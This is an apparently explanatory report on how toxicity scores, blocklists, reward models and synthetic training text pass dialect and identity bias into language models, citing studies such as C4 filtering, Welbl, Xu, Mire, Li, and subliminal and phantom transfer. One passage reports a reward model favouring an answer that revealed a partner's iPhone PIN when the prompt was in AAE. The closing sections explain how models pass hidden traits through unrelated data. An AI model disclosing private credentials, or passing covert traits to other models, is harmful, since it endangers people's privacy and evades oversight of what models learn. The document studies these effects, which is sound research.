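Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to check a published score by running the text again. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

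Researchers can still use the archived scores to compare new classifiers with Perspective on old texts. But they can't get Perspective scores for texts that aren't in the archive, such as new control sentences or the output of a language model released in 2027. Results on RealToxicityPrompts will stop being comparable between old and new models, because the benchmark uses Perspective to score each model's output.

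### Filtering the pretraining text

Even a simple word list can remove some groups' text more than others'. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of 365 million English web pages used to pretrain models such as T5. Its makers had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

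| Estimated dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list removed about 8% of pages but 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Much of what it removed was harmless. Only about 31% of a sample of deleted pages were mainly sexual, and others were about medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were the identity terms most likely to get a page deleted. The team read 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

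The dialect figures come from the Blodgett tool, which was trained on tweets and may be less reliable on web pages. The list also includes the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which probably helps the tool recognise AAE, so this one word may account for some of the gap.

C4's blocklist removes some harmless uses of "gay" from a model's pretraining data, but also some hateful ones. It is unclear which matters more for a toxicity classifier built on that model, and Dodge and colleagues did not train models with and without the blocklist to find out.

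Welbl and colleagues trained language models on text filtered with Perspective. They first trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on all of C4, which had already been filtered with a word list. They then trained the same kind of model on only the pages that scored no more than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection. Only 0.6% of C4 pages score 0.5 or higher, so the strictest filter mainly removed pages that Perspective rated as probably harmless.

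The team measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. Filtering raised it for every kind of text, but not equally:

- It rose more for tweets in AAE than for white-aligned tweets, although AAE already had the higher loss (5.53 against 4.77).
- It rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors. Before filtering, the two had almost the same loss (3.414 and 3.412).
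- It rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering.

The last two gaps are good evidence that the filter had an effect, because the unfiltered model did not have them, but the reason is less certain. The filtered models had less text to learn from, although the team saw no sign of overfitting. Even an unbiased filter might raise the loss on AAE tweets if those tweets contain more swearing. To show that Perspective's bias was responsible, researchers would have to compare it with a fairer filter that removes the same amount of text.

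Filtering also made the language model's internal features slightly less useful for detecting toxicity. A simple classifier built on those features had an F1 of 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one. Welbl and colleagues do not report these scores by group, so it isn't clear whose comments the second classifier misjudged.

Loss can miss a serious bias when a developer filters what a model writes instead of what it learns from. The team proves that if such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token (a word or part of a word) rises by no more than

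−ln(ε) ÷ n

for a text of n tokens. A filter could reject 99% of all 100-token texts about actresses, and the loss on them would rise by at most 0.046.

### When the filter is also the judge

Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective as the filter because it most closely matched their automatic test, which also used Perspective. They also asked people to rate some of the same models' output. In one comparison, the models continued tweets in AAE and white-aligned English. The Perspective figures are the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, and the human figures are average ratings from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

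| Model and measure | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, Perspective | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter, Perspective | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered, human raters | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, human raters | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the models' continuations as more toxic after AAE tweets, with and without the filter. Human raters found no clear difference, but they rated only 100 continuations in each condition, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a small gap. The two measures also aren't equivalent, since Perspective's depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations and the human raters' is an average.

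After the strongest interventions, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering that model's score would increasingly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

### Scores that steer or train a model

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. They fine-tuned it on harmless comments, steered its choice of words with a classifier, steered it with a second language model, or picked the least toxic of ten outputs. All four methods relied on human labels from Civil Comments, so any bias would have come from people and, in three of the methods, reached GPT-2 through another model.

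The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 50 equally likely words. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Before any treatment, perplexity was about three times as high for tweets in African American English as for white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Another steering method at full strength raised that ratio to almost 400.

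Crowdworkers compared the treated models' continuations of 100 tweet openings, half of them in AAE, with the original GPT-2's. They found the treated models' text less toxic for both dialects, but judged the continuations of AAE tweets to be worse and to change the subject more often.

Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, which link AAE and identity terms to toxicity. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with balanced labels. Their training data were online comments and their tests were tweets, so performance on AAE may have dropped more because AAE was rarer in the comments. They also used Perspective to decide which test tweets were harmless. This excluded harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged, which may be the ones the treated models handled worst.

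Reward models use scores in a different way. In the standard method, training moves the chance of an answer towards

new P(answer) ∝ old P(answer) × e^(r ÷ β)

where r is the reward and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in AAE or white-aligned English, and the reward model scores the AAE version 1 point lower. If β is 0.5, the white-aligned answer becomes e², or 7.4, times as likely, and the share of AAE answers falls from 50% to 12%.

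Mire and colleagues tested whether 17 reward models penalise African American English (AAE). They used fixed rules to convert 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, into AAE. All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, when someone asked for their partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model favoured a refusal in standard English but an answer that revealed the PIN in AAE.

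Every reward model also scored the AAE versions lower on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The result did not hold for human-written text. On 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and human translations, six models significantly preferred white-aligned English, nine preferred AAE and two had no clear preference. AAE-speaking students had rated one part of the rule-based translation only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the lower scores may reflect awkward sentences rather than the dialect. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because most are tweets with no prompt to answer.

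The study shows a bias in these scores that training could pass on to a language model, but it did not include training a model on them. Any bias passed on would also concern how the model writes, so a chatbot might avoid AAE in its own answers but still judge other people's AAE fairly.

### Synthetic training text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on mixtures of real examples and text that the model had written itself. They call the spread of bias through such text "bias inheritance". They fine-tuned the model separately on mixtures with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% synthetic examples. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which is far behind current models.

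The team deliberately prompted the model to write biased text. For gender, the model wrote biographies of people in six professions, and for culture, it answered survey questions in roles such as "a person influenced by Arabic culture". Some prompts named the group, others indicated it only through a first name, and some had the model compare two people. The tests covered ten tasks, including toxicity detection in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish.

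| Task | Effect of adding biased synthetic text |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech, offensive or vulgar language, or spam | Macro-F1 generally rose at shares of 10% and 20% |
| Detecting homophobia, misogyny, insults or other social bias | Macro-F1 fell, and fell further as the share grew |
| Identifying a person's profession from a biography | Accuracy rose for men and fell for women |
| Recommending a salary | Salaries rose for both, but more for men |

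The first two rows suggest that the synthetic text did not simply damage the model, since it helped with some kinds of toxicity detection. But the division between the rows is blurry, because the team put a Spanish misogyny dataset in the first and a Portuguese one in the second. Macro-F1 also doesn't distinguish missed toxic text from harmless text wrongly flagged.

Repeating the process made the bias worse, even though the synthetic biographies now came from a neutral prompt that did not mention gender. In each round, these biographies made up 50% of the training data. The salary gap widened from round to round, and accuracy on the profession task eventually fell for men as well as women.

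The direction of the bias depended on the model. After training on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. A small DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favour, while four sizes of Qwen3 shifted in men's. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety training had made GPT-4o-mini favour underrepresented groups and that training on its own text strengthened this tendency.

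In the main experiments, the same model generates the text and is then trained on it. The results therefore show that a model's own text can strengthen a bias, but not that the text would give the bias to a model without it.

The team also tried three remedies. One put a warning in front of each synthetic text that it might be biased. Another masked names, pronouns and other words that identify a group. The third added a penalty to the training loss,

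(average embedding of real text − average embedding of synthetic text)²

which pushes the model to represent the two kinds of text alike.

The warning worked best on simple tasks such as identifying a profession. Masking was most useful when only 5% of the data were synthetic, and the penalty did best on salary and hiring recommendations. None of the three worked well on the homophobia, misogyny and insult tasks when the model had answered the survey questions as a member of one culture. Masking, like scrubbing, is limited because it leaves proxy words in place. The penalty compares only averages, and two collections can have the same average even if one describes women and men very differently.

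A correction may spread through synthetic text too. *UniDetox* (2025) derived text from GPT-2 XL that was meant to make language models less toxic, and training on it reduced toxicity in three models from other developers. Ordinary text from GPT-2 XL also made those models less toxic, so some of the effect may have come from further training on any text of that kind. The experiment measured how toxic the models' output was, not whether they treated groups differently.

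### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic text can even pass on a trait that it never mentions. Cloud and others reported in 2025 that a "teacher" language model with a favourite animal could pass the preference to a "student" model trained only on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. They called this subliminal learning.

Their explanation depends on a shared starting model. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. If the student takes one small training step to match the teacher's output on some unrelated text, then under squared loss

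step = η JᵀJΔ, so step · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

where J records how the output for that text responds to each weight. The product can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about.

A simple model with two weights shows how a student model could pick up a toxicity bias from a teacher's scores on unrelated text. The model's toxicity score for an unrelated text is the sum of the weights, and its score for "gay" is the second weight alone. Both weights start at 0. Biased training raises the teacher's second weight to 2, so its score for the unrelated text is also 2. Training a student with the same starting weights to match that score raises both of its weights to 1. Its score for "gay" is now 1, although it never trained on the word. In a student with a different internal structure, the unrelated text might affect only the first weight,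 and the score for "gay" would stay at 0.

Later work found that bias can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes experiments by Draganov and others in which biases passed between different model families, such as Gemma and GPT. The teacher models wrote short answers to ordinary questions instead of numbers, and the researchers deleted every explicit mention of the bias. The remaining text probably still had small differences in wording that another model could learn from. The paper also cites another experiment in which a preference survived after researchers paraphrased the text.

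Jürß and Liò also looked for these traces by comparing suspect datasets with text from unbiased models. Their method's estimates of a bias's topic correlated with the truth at 0.83 when the researchers knew which model was the teacher, and at 0.46 when they did not.

None of this shows that toxicity bias passes through unrelated data. The biases in these experiments were attitudes to things like animals, places and religions, and a model can like or dislike a topic without misjudging whether comments about it are toxic. To test for toxicity bias, researchers could fine-tune a teacher to flag harmless comments containing the word "gay", have it write text on other subjects, and train students on that text. Other students would train on text the teacher wrote before the fine-tuning. If the first group flagged more harmless comments about gay people than the second, the bias would have passed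 through the text. Repeating the test with students from a different model family would show whether the transfer depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.
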